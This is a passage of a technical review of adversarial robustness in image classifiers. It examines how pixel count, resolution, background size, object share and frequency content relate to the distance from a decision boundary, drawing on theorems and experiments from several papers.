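They prove that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to perturbations at a picture and at its rotated copies, and they conclude that such networks have better robustness guarantees. This does not settle the matter either, because the sensitivity can be equally high at every copy. The mean-brightness rule, for example, has the same sensitivity at every shifted copy of the dot, and the boundary is $1/\sqrt{d}$ away from each copy. They also note in their proof that the symmetry does not limit how the network responds to perturbations that do not resemble a rotation, and most small adversarial perturbations are of that kind.

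*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights almost always have adversarial examples close to any given input. The distance is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's norm, where $d$ here is the number of values at each position, not the number of pixels. This essentially matches the best known result for fully connected networks, so it provides no evidence that sharing weights across positions makes networks less robust. The bound is weak for photographs, which have only three values at each position, and the proof does not cover trained networks.

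## Whether more pixels alone make images easier to attack

Shift-invariant networks trained by Singla and colleagues become easier to attack on images of a white dot as the grey background around the dot grows. But adding grey increases the number of pixels in the image as well as shrinking the share that the dot fills. If extra pixels make any network easier to fool, whatever those pixels show, the dot's relative size may have little to do with the result.

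### Two ways of adding pixels

Widening the background leaves the object as it was, so its share of the picture falls. Raising the resolution enlarges the object and the background together, so the share stays the same. For a classifier that uses mean brightness, the distance to the boundary is $ck/\sqrt{d}$ in L2 and $ck/d$ in L-infinity. Doubling the sides of a 28 by 28 picture whose object has a contrast of 0.5 gives:

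| Picture | Object | Area ratio | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 7 × 7 | 6.25% | 0.875 | 0.031 |
| 56 × 56, wider background | 7 × 7 | 1.56% | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| 56 × 56, higher resolution | 14 × 14 | 6.25% | 1.75 | 0.031 |

The wider background halves the L2 distance and the higher resolution doubles it. The doubling adds little robustness, because the attacker still changes each pixel by 0.031 and just has four times as many pixels to change. To compare pictures of different sizes, researchers often use the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values in the picture. For the mean-brightness rule, the square root of the MSE is $ck/d$, the contrast times the area ratio. By this formula, resolution alone should not change the L-infinity distance or the MSE.

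*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) proves a similar result about the best possible classifier. If every picture is enlarged by copying each pixel into a $b \times b$ block, the limit on the L2 distance that any classifier can achieve grows by a factor of exactly $b$. It grows at least that much because a classifier for the large pictures can average each block and then apply the best small-picture classifier. Averaging divides the L2 norm of a perturbation by at least $b$, so the attacker needs a perturbation $b$ times as large. Growth in proportion to the side of the picture is therefore the neutral result, and a network whose L2 distance grows more slowly has lost robustness it could have kept.

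### Networks with random weights

A network's robustness depends on its number of inputs even before training, when its weights are random. Consider one unit with $d$ inputs. Standard initialization gives its weights a variance of $1/d$ to keep the size of its output independent of $d$, so a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An L-infinity perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move the output by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. An L2 perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move it by only about $\epsilon$, whatever $d$ is.

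Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that deep networks behave in the same way at the start of training. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), but not the residual connections used in ResNets. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to $d$, but they held the average weight fixed.

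If training kept the gradient's L2 norm and the size of the score the same, doubling an image's height and width would halve the L-infinity distance and leave the L2 distance unchanged. This would be true whether the new pixels showed background or finer detail.

A large gradient suggests a nearby adversarial example but does not guarantee one, because the gradient may change within a short distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives such a guarantee for random convolutional networks with two classes. For any picture with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded L2 length changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. The bound depends on the architecture but not on the number of pixels. When most values are well away from zero, it is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the total number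 of values in the picture. Daniely's 2025 theorem had only the number of values at each position under the square root, instead of $d$.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who moves continuously along the gradient. With high probability, the score is at most some constant $a$ in size, the gradient's L2 norm is at least some constant $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$ from the picture. The norm therefore stays above $2C/3$ over that distance, and the attacker changes the score by at least

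$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which is enough to reverse its sign. To show that the gradient changes this slowly, Daniely and Mehalel prove that no convolutional layer stretches a perturbation by more than a constant factor. They split the picture into spatial frequencies, which a convolution processes separately, and bound the stretching at each frequency.

These networks are untrained, so their predictions are meaningless, and the theorem does not establish how far training moves the decision boundary. It also assumes that the depth is fixed, that the activations are smooth rather than ReLUs, and that the number of values at each position grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. Photographs have three values at each position whatever their size, so the theorem does not strictly apply to large ones.

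### A wider background after training

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) put grey borders of increasing width around MNIST digits, without resizing the digits, and trained a convolutional network on each version. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy became smaller, then eventually levelled off. The networks also became less robust to L-infinity attacks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

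The mean-brightness formula fits only part of this result because it predicts an L2 distance that keeps falling. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, describe a mechanism that predicts the distance will level off. They study a fully connected network and train only its first layer. If the training pictures never vary in some directions, gradient descent leaves the initial random weights in those directions unchanged. For example, the pixels in a black border are zero in every picture, so their weights stay random and an attacker can exploit them.

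If $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are unused in this way, the L2 norm of the perturbation in their proof has an upper bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/\ell}$. If only the border pixels count as unused, this factor is 1.76 for a digit in a 34 by 34 picture and 1.15 in a 56 by 56 picture, and it can never drop below 1. The proof is only analogous to the border experiment, because a convolutional network uses the same weights on the border as on the digit.

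Changes to training can reduce this weakness. On MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights moved the boundary farther away in the unused directions but hardly changed its distance in the others. Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights stop mattering once training has converged, and smaller initial weights helped only slightly in their simulations. But their theorem relies on small random differences between clusters of pictures in the directions that carry no signal. A border that is identical in every picture has no such differences, so leftover weights still seem the more likely cause here.

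Removing redundant dimensions does not reliably make classifiers robust to attack. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that dimension reduction gives less robustness than one would expect if redundancy were the whole problem.

### A higher resolution after training

When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool with perturbations of a given L2 norm, even though a classifier could in principle have withstood larger ones than before. With adversarial training, the L2 perturbation needed to fool the network doubled each time the image's side length doubled, from 28 to 56 pixels and from 56 to 112, as expected if pixel count alone has no effect.

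Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew with the square root of the number of pixels, and the larger pictures were more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy on unperturbed pictures began to fall.

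Copied pixels add no information, whereas a sharper photograph shows new detail. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested real detail by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
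- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the network has to identify which of ten generators made each one.

They combined four architectures with four training regimes (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising) at each resolution, for a total of 192 networks. The attack was a version of PGD with no effective budget, which took small steps until the label changed. For each network, they reported the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

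This MSE fell steeply as resolution rose. For the most robust VegSeed network at each size, it went from $6.67 \times 10^{-4}$ at 64 pixels to $4.32 \times 10^{-5}$ at 400, a factor of 15. Multiplying by the number of values ($3 \times 64^2 = 12{,}288$ and $3 \times 400^2 = 480{,}000$) and taking the square root gives the L2 norm:

| Image set and network | MSE, 64 pixels | MSE, 400 pixels | L2, 64 pixels | L2, 400 pixels | L2 at 400 if MSE had stayed the same |
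|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust | $6.67 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.32 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.86 | 4.55 | 17.9 |
| Food-30, most robust | $3.15 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.66 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.97 | 5.21 | 12.3 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | $7.11 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.28 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.93 | 1.25 | 5.8 |
| ResynthDB, undefended ResNet-50 | $6.93 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.26 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.29 | 0.16 | 1.8 |

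For the most robust networks, the total L2 perturbation rose with resolution, but by far less than the neutral factor of 6.25, so the MSE fell and the attacker needed much smaller changes per pixel. An evaluator who used an L2 budget of 3.0 at every size would still conclude that higher resolution helped on VegSeed, because attacks within that budget fool more than 90% of the images at 64 pixels and fewer than 90% at 400. The undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB lost robustness by both measures.

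On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at 400, both adversarially trained. Image sizes are easier to compare on Food-30, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size. The MSE on Food-30 fell by a factor of 5.6.

The object's share can't explain any of this, because the same photographs appear at every resolution. The mean-brightness formula predicts no change in MSE, so these networks must have lost robustness in some other way. The number of inputs to the network can't fully explain the loss either, because one of the four architectures used CLIP, a pretrained network whose input is always resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Its MSE on Food-30 without a defence still fell from $3.99 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.12 \times 10^{-7}$. Finer detail may give networks additional features that help with classification but are easy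 to disturb. The networks for smaller images were also usually less accurate before the attack, so some of the lost robustness may reflect a trade-off with accuracy.

Haldar and colleagues also found that networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at 256 pixels than on smaller copies of the same images.

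### Theorems that cover every classifier

Several theorems seem to make vulnerability unavoidable in high dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues consider pictures with values between 0 and 1, and a classifier that gives a certain label to at most half of all possible pictures. They assume that the probability density of the class with that label is nowhere more than $U$ times that of uniform noise. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a misprint, the probability that a picture from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ is at least

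$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this is 99.3% for any number of pixels, because nearly every point in a high-dimensional cube lies close to any region that fills half of it. But $U = 1$ describes a class whose images are all random noise.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) drops the assumption about density by counting all possible $n$ by $n$ pictures. In every class but one, changing a number of pixels proportional to $n$, out of $n^2$, is enough to change the label of most pictures. Almost all of those pictures are static as well. The paper's example of a classifier within a constant factor of this limit checks whether the pixel values add up to more than half the maximum. This is the mean-brightness rule, so a rule close to the best possible for static can be very weak for a small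 object on grey.

Unlike static, real classes are strongly localised in the space of images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies to have enough images, then fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$. The average $\lambda$ for VegSeed was 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96, so the classes are more localised at higher resolution. $U$ is then at least $e^{\lambda d}$, and Shafahi and colleagues' bound is above zero only for an MSE of roughly $\lambda/\pi$ or more. At 32 pixels a side, this MSE is about 0.25, enough to turn any picture into plain grey.

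With localisation, this argument that robust classifiers are impossible no longer holds, but that doesn't show that they exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal showing that localisation is necessary for a robust classifier to exist. To guarantee that one exists, the classes must also be well separated, which is generally infeasible to check for photographs.

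### Pixel count or the object's share

Pixel count can help explain why smaller changes per pixel fool a network trained on larger images. But it is a poor predictor of robustness across datasets. Shafahi and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, with networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

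Pixel count cannot explain why one photograph is easier to attack than another when both are given to the same network. A classifier that takes 224 by 224 color images receives 150,528 values whether a gull fills the frame or only one corner. If the photograph with the smaller gull is closer to the decision boundary, the cause must be the gull's share of the image or something that tends to accompany a small object, such as low contrast or a cluttered background.

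The border experiments are harder to interpret, because a wider border adds pixels and shrinks the digit's share of the picture at the same time. A cleaner test would compare two 56 by 56 pictures of the same digit, one with a border and one with the digit enlarged. Both would have the same number of pixels, but the digit's share would be four times as large in the second. The mean-brightness formula predicts that the enlarged digit is four times as far from the boundary in L2, while a network with the same score and gradient norm on both pictures would show no difference. Haldar and colleagues added borders to MNIST and Shafahi and colleagues enlarged it, but neither group did both, and their networks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

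## Experiments that change the training data and measure the boundary

Widening a border or raising the resolution changes several properties of the training images at once. In a more selective experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2020) moved or removed one piece of label information, retrained the network, and measured how the decision boundary had moved in each direction. They concluded that networks form boundaries only along discriminative features, the properties of the training images that help tell the classes apart, and are approximately invariant in every other direction. If this also holds for regions of an image, an attacker should gain little from changing a background that carries no information about the label.

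### Measuring distance in chosen directions

They measured the margin $\rho_{\mathcal{S}}(x)$, the L2 distance to the boundary within a chosen subspace of directions $\mathcal{S}$. They estimated it with a version of DeepFool that takes steps only within $\mathcal{S}$, which gives an upper bound. They let pixel values go outside the range from 0 to 1 because they wanted to locate the boundary and did not need realistic pictures.

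For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the margin has an exact formula:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{S}}(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|P_{\mathcal{S}}\, w\|_2}$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{S}}\,w$ is the part of the weight vector that lies in $\mathcal{S}$. The margin equals the ordinary distance to the boundary when measured along $w$, and it is infinite at right angles to $w$ because moving that way never changes the score.

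They first tested artificial data in which each example is a list of 100 numbers. One direction separates the two classes, and the other 99 contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation ensured that the useful direction did not coincide with any single input. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples, and it classified all the test examples correctly. They also trained a linear classifier for comparison. The median margins were:

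| Directions searched | Deep network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| 3 of the noise directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| 3 random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

(The printed formula for the data puts each class 5 from the midpoint, which would give a margin of 5 in the first row. The measured values fit classes that are 5 apart.)

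The margin of 102.0 is 41 times the margin along the useful direction, but it comes from a search over only three noise directions. When the search covers all 99, the margin falls to about five times that along the useful direction. The deep network is therefore only approximately invariant to the noise, and its slight dependence on many noise directions adds up.

The last row shows that the choice of directions matters. Projecting any weight vector onto a random subspace with $S$ of the $D$ dimensions keeps about $\sqrt{S/D}$ of its length, so a linear classifier's margin within that subspace should be about $\sqrt{D/S}$ times its full distance to the boundary. For three directions out of 100, this predicts a margin of 14.4, close to the measured 12.1. Random directions all contain a little of the useful one, so margins measured along them don't show the difference between used and unused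 directions.

The noise margins are finite partly because the training set is. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples. Its weight along the useful direction grows in proportion to $N$, because every example pushes it the same way. Its weights along the noise directions grow only as $\sqrt{N}$, because the pushes mostly cancel. If the useful feature has strength $\epsilon$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the margin in $S$ noise directions is typically

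$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{S}}$$

times the margin along the useful direction. With $\epsilon = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $S = 99$ this ratio is 50, whereas the measured ratios were 15 for the fully trained linear classifier and 5 for the deep network. Both depended on the noise more than the one-step formula predicts.

### Swapping low and high frequencies

Nobody knows in advance which directions are discriminative in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth shading (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). They measured the margin in blocks of neighbouring frequencies. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the margins were roughly even across the spectrum.

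The pattern on MNIST and ImageNet has two possible causes. The label information that the networks use may lie mostly in the low frequencies, or convolutional networks may respond weakly to fine patterns regardless of the training data, because they repeatedly average and shrink their feature maps.

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, the researchers reversed the order of the frequency components in every image, so that the lowest became the highest, and trained new networks on the results. The reversal loses no information and preserves the L2 distance between any two images. The margins at low and high frequencies largely swapped on both datasets, whereas the large margins would have stayed at high frequencies if the architecture alone had caused them. On CIFAR-10, the margins at low and high frequencies had differed little before the reversal.

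This supports a causal claim because the experimenters changed the data and kept the architecture the same. The comparison is cleanest on MNIST, where LeNet reached 99.35% accuracy on ordinary digits and 99.34% on the swapped ones. On ImageNet, they compared a public ResNet-50, whose training settings they did not know, with one they trained on swapped images for 68 of the planned 90 rounds. The public network reached 76.2% accuracy and the one trained on swapped images reached 68.1%. The swapped margins were also not an exact mirror image of the originals, so the architecture may still have some influence.

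Reversing the order of the frequencies moved contrast as well as label information, because low frequencies in photographs have much more contrast than high ones. The experiment shows that the data largely determine where the margins are small, but not whether label information or contrast is responsible.

### Removing frequencies

The even margins on CIFAR-10 suggested that networks trained on it use features at all frequencies, including fine patterns that people barely notice. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies in the training images. A DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) trained on these blurred images had large margins at high frequencies. It classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, about 3 percentage points fewer than a network trained on ordinary images. But the network trained on ordinary images classified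 only 27.5% of blurred images correctly, because removing the high frequencies moved the images across boundaries it had formed at those frequencies.

The boundaries also disappeared from a network that already had them. After a few more rounds of training on blurred images only, the DenseNet trained on ordinary images became invariant to high frequencies too. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a network on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 and then changed the mixture:

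| Stage of training | Accuracy, low-frequency images | Accuracy, high-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| Then low-frequency only | 87.8% | 10.0% |
| Then both kinds again | 86.1% | 59.1% |

In the middle stage, the network lost its high-frequency boundaries even though they did not reduce its accuracy on the images it was still training on. Accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to chance and recovered when training included those images again.

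This appears to conflict with the theory of Melamed and colleagues, in which a network keeps its random initial weights along directions where the training data never vary, and so remains easy to attack along them. Two differences may explain the conflict. Melamed and colleagues analysed a fully connected network, whereas a small convolutional filter has to process high and low frequencies with the same few weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors also trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that the training data do not reinforce.

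Another experiment shows that networks do not use every discriminative feature. When the researchers removed the low frequencies from MNIST instead, a ResNet-18 still reached 98.7% accuracy, so the high frequencies contain nearly enough information to identify every digit. But networks trained on ordinary MNIST have large margins for high frequencies, which means they rely mainly on the low ones. By the same logic, even if a background carries label information, the boundary may not be close in the directions that change the background.

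All these filtering experiments set the removed frequencies to zero in every training image, but the background of a photograph is rarely blank, even when it is unrelated to the label. Only the artificial dataset had directions that varied without giving information about the label, and the networks trained on it were not convolutional.

### A weak simple feature against a strong complicated one

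Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also built a 100-dimensional dataset in which two directions carry information about the class and the other 98 are noise. Along the first direction, a small offset $\epsilon$ separates the classes. Along the second, the classes alternate in stripes whose centres are 10 apart, so a classifier that separates the stripes can keep every example 5 from the boundary.

When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the trained networks used the stripes to separate the classes and were almost invariant to the first direction. Above 0.5, they abruptly switched to separating the classes along the first direction alone. All the networks classified every test example correctly. At the switch, the boundary was at most about 0.5 from a typical example, a tenth of the distance possible with the stripes. Different random seeds gave the same result.

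The researchers conjecture that training favours solutions in which a straight line between two examples of the same class stays within that class's region. With stripes, such a line passes through the other class's region. They have no proof, and say other tendencies of training might cause the same switch.

In photographs, a slight difference in average brightness is a simple feature like the offset, while the shape of an object that can appear anywhere is more like the stripes. Training could therefore produce a boundary that depends on the brightness difference even when a boundary based on the object would be much farther from the images. The shift-invariant networks that separated white dots from black dots by mean brightness behaved this way.

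### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves the training images only slightly but changes the boundary a great deal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured networks trained against L2 perturbations, with a budget of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Margins increased at all frequencies, and most at high ones. In the CIFAR-10 training runs, however, the perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency. As in the dataset with two useful features, a small shift of the training images in one set of directions moved the boundary in orthogonal directions.

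Changing a few training images is enough to move the boundary near them. The researchers took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool, and continued training. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 images that the researchers had left unchanged.

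These results concern frequencies, but adversarial training may also affect which pixels a network uses. Earlier experiments had found that adversarially trained networks have sparse saliency maps, with most pixels having almost no influence on the score. In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, gave a proof for networks with one hidden layer. An L-infinity perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change a score by up to about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. They studied a variant of adversarial training in the limit of many examples, many units and a shrinking budget. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

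$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the average gradient norm over the data. The second measures how large the network's weights must be, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to push small entries to exactly zero, which makes the saliency map sparse.

A linear example, which is not in their paper, shows how this could matter for the background. Suppose the object is always in the same place. Its pixels differ from mid-grey by 0.3, brighter in one class and darker in the other, and the background has a faint tint of 0.01 that also differs between the classes. The L-infinity distance to the boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_1$, which is at most a weighted average of these contrasts, so the most robust classifier under this norm puts all its weight on the object. Under the L2 norm, the best weights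 are proportional to the contrasts, so each background pixel gets a thirtieth of the weight of an object pixel. If the object can appear anywhere, however, a shift-invariant linear classifier has to weight all pixels equally, so it cannot ignore the background under either norm.

Lunk and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training with larger L-infinity budgets gave both models smaller gradient norms and sparser saliency maps. Neither L2 adversarial training nor weight decay made the maps sparser, which fits the theory. But they counted near-zero gradient entries without checking whether these were on the object or the background, so a sparse map could still include background pixels.

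### The number of directions that lead to the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (November 2026) found at least 50 directions that lead to a nearby boundary for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. That is more than the claim that networks form boundaries only along discriminative features might suggest. For each image, which has 3,072 values, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on, stopping at 50 directions.

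They report accuracies at each perturbation length, from which one can work out how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance:

| L2 distance | Ordinary ResNet-50, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
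| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found the boundary nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first. It was usually close in random mixtures of these directions too, so it approaches the image across a broad region, not just in a few isolated directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary away and made it flatter. Their search finds one direction at a time, so the distances are upper bounds.

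Such a search on a linear classifier with ten classes would find at most nine directions, because only nine flat boundaries separate the image's class from the others. Finding 50 directions shows that the network's boundaries curve in ways that involve many features. This is compatible with the even margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors measured on CIFAR-10. It is also compatible with approximate invariance in most directions, since 50 is only 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, although the true number of nearby directions could be much larger.

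MNIST networks had fewer such directions. The search found fewer than 30 for over 95% of the test images, and the distances were larger. This may be partly because most MNIST pixels are already close to pure black or white, which limits the perturbations the search can use.

### The same pictures with different labels

The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 could come from the pictures or from the task. To separate these explanations, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts with a randomly chosen MNIST digit. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object in the photograph. Both groups of networks saw images from the same distribution, and only the labels differed.

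They attacked the networks with FGSM at L-infinity sizes from 0 to 0.3 and summarised the accuracy $f(\epsilon)$ in one score:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)} \int_0^{0.3} f(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

A score of 1 means that the attack never reduces accuracy, and a score near 0 means that accuracy collapses at once. Dividing by $f(0)$ makes networks with different starting accuracies easier to compare. The averages over 20 fully trained networks of each kind were:

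| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blends, name the digit | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blends, name the object | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On the blended images, classifying the digit was about three to six times as robust as classifying the object, even though the digit's strokes cover only part of the image and the photograph fills all of it. The area that carries the label therefore cannot be the only influence on robustness. The strong contrast and simple shapes of digits may matter more.

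In the digit task, photographs are paired with digits at random, so the background carries no information about the label. Adding the photographs cut the robustness scores to 46%, 52% and 48% of their old values. But blending also halves the digit's contrast, so a perturbation half as large can have the same effect on it. If this alone halved every distance to the boundary, the score would fall to half its old value or slightly above. Most of the drop, and perhaps all of it, could therefore come from the lower contrast. Blending photographs with a blank image instead of a digit, and digits with a plain grey image, would have separated the effect of lower contrast from that of clutter.

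Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset before the other, which mostly made little difference to the final scores. For example, training on CIFAR-10 first changed LeNet's score on MNIST from 0.52 to 0.50. One would expect such small changes if boundaries last only as long as the training data sustain them. All these results come from FGSM, a weak attack that can make networks look more robust than they are.

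### Training data at a larger scale

Comparisons of public models can cover far more training data, but with much less control. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They averaged the attack success rate over six kinds of image change, counting only images that a model had classified correctly beforehand wherever they had the originals. With $n$ as the number of training images, the best fit was

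$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} n$$

Each tenfold increase in data went with a drop of 3.16 percentage points. But larger models usually train on more data (the correlation was 0.59). When the researchers fitted data and model size together, the effect of a tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Over the whole range of training sets, the first estimate implies a difference of about 13 points and the second only about 2.

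The content of the training data may have mattered more than its quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as much data did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to careful data selection, although the models also differ in design and training method.

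These figures are weak evidence of the distance to the boundary, because a model could do well on every test and still have a boundary very close to each photograph. None of the attacks used gradients or searched for a small perturbation. They included random changes of colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, and blur and noise. One test used artistic renditions of the same kinds of object instead of perturbed photographs.

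One of their smaller experiments bears more directly on invariance. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours. The networks gained invariance only to the kinds of variation present in the training images.

### From frequencies to places

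Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins along frequency directions, and each frequency pattern covers the entire image, including both object and background. We therefore can't tell from the large margins at high frequencies whether an attacker would do better to change the object or the background.

The result from the artificial dataset is simple to apply to pixel positions if the object never moves, because each pixel then always shows the object or always shows the background. If the background carries no label information, its pixels resemble the noise directions in that dataset, and the margin along those pixels should be large.

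Even in this case, a large background may be less safe than it seems, because a tiny accidental dependence on each pixel can add up. The gull's photograph has 147,456 background values. With 10,000 training images and a useful feature five times as strong as the noise, the one-step formula gives a background margin only 1.3 times the margin along the useful feature. The same formula gave a ratio of 50 for the artificial dataset, which had only 99 noise directions. The true ratio for the photograph should be higher than 1.3, because real background pixels vary together and so have fewer independent directions.

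If the object can appear anywhere, no pixel is always background. A pixel that shows sea in one photograph can show part of a gull in another, so the network has to respond to gull-like patterns there. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it responds to those patterns everywhere, even in places where no training image had a gull. An attacker can exploit this by drawing faint traces of another class's pattern on the background.

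A simple model shows how much this depends on the network. Suppose it has one filter for a gull's pattern and one for a tern's, and the two patterns are at right angles to each other. The network divides the photograph into 49 squares, adds up the part of each filter's response that exceeds a threshold $t$, and chooses the class with the larger total. One square contains a gull pattern with an L2 norm of 1, and the other 48 are plain. An attacker who draws tern patterns of strength $s$ on $m$ plain squares reaches the boundary when $m(s-t) = 1-t$, at an L2 cost of $\sqrt{m}\,s$. With the best choice of $m$, the distances are:

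| Threshold $t$ | Changing the object only | Changing the background only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The background carries no label information in any of these cases. It is still easier to attack than the object when the threshold is low, because many faint patterns add up. When the threshold is high, the network does not respond to faint patterns, so the object is easier to attack. Training on cluttered backgrounds might raise the threshold, since chance responses to clutter would otherwise make the totals unreliable. None of the boundary measurements above tested this.

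Some evidence suggests that the object's location matters for attacks. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* studied perturbations that change as few pixels as possible, and found that the changed pixels tended to coincide with meaningful features of the image. This observation was qualitative, and attacks that change few pixels may concentrate on the object more than attacks that spread small changes widely.

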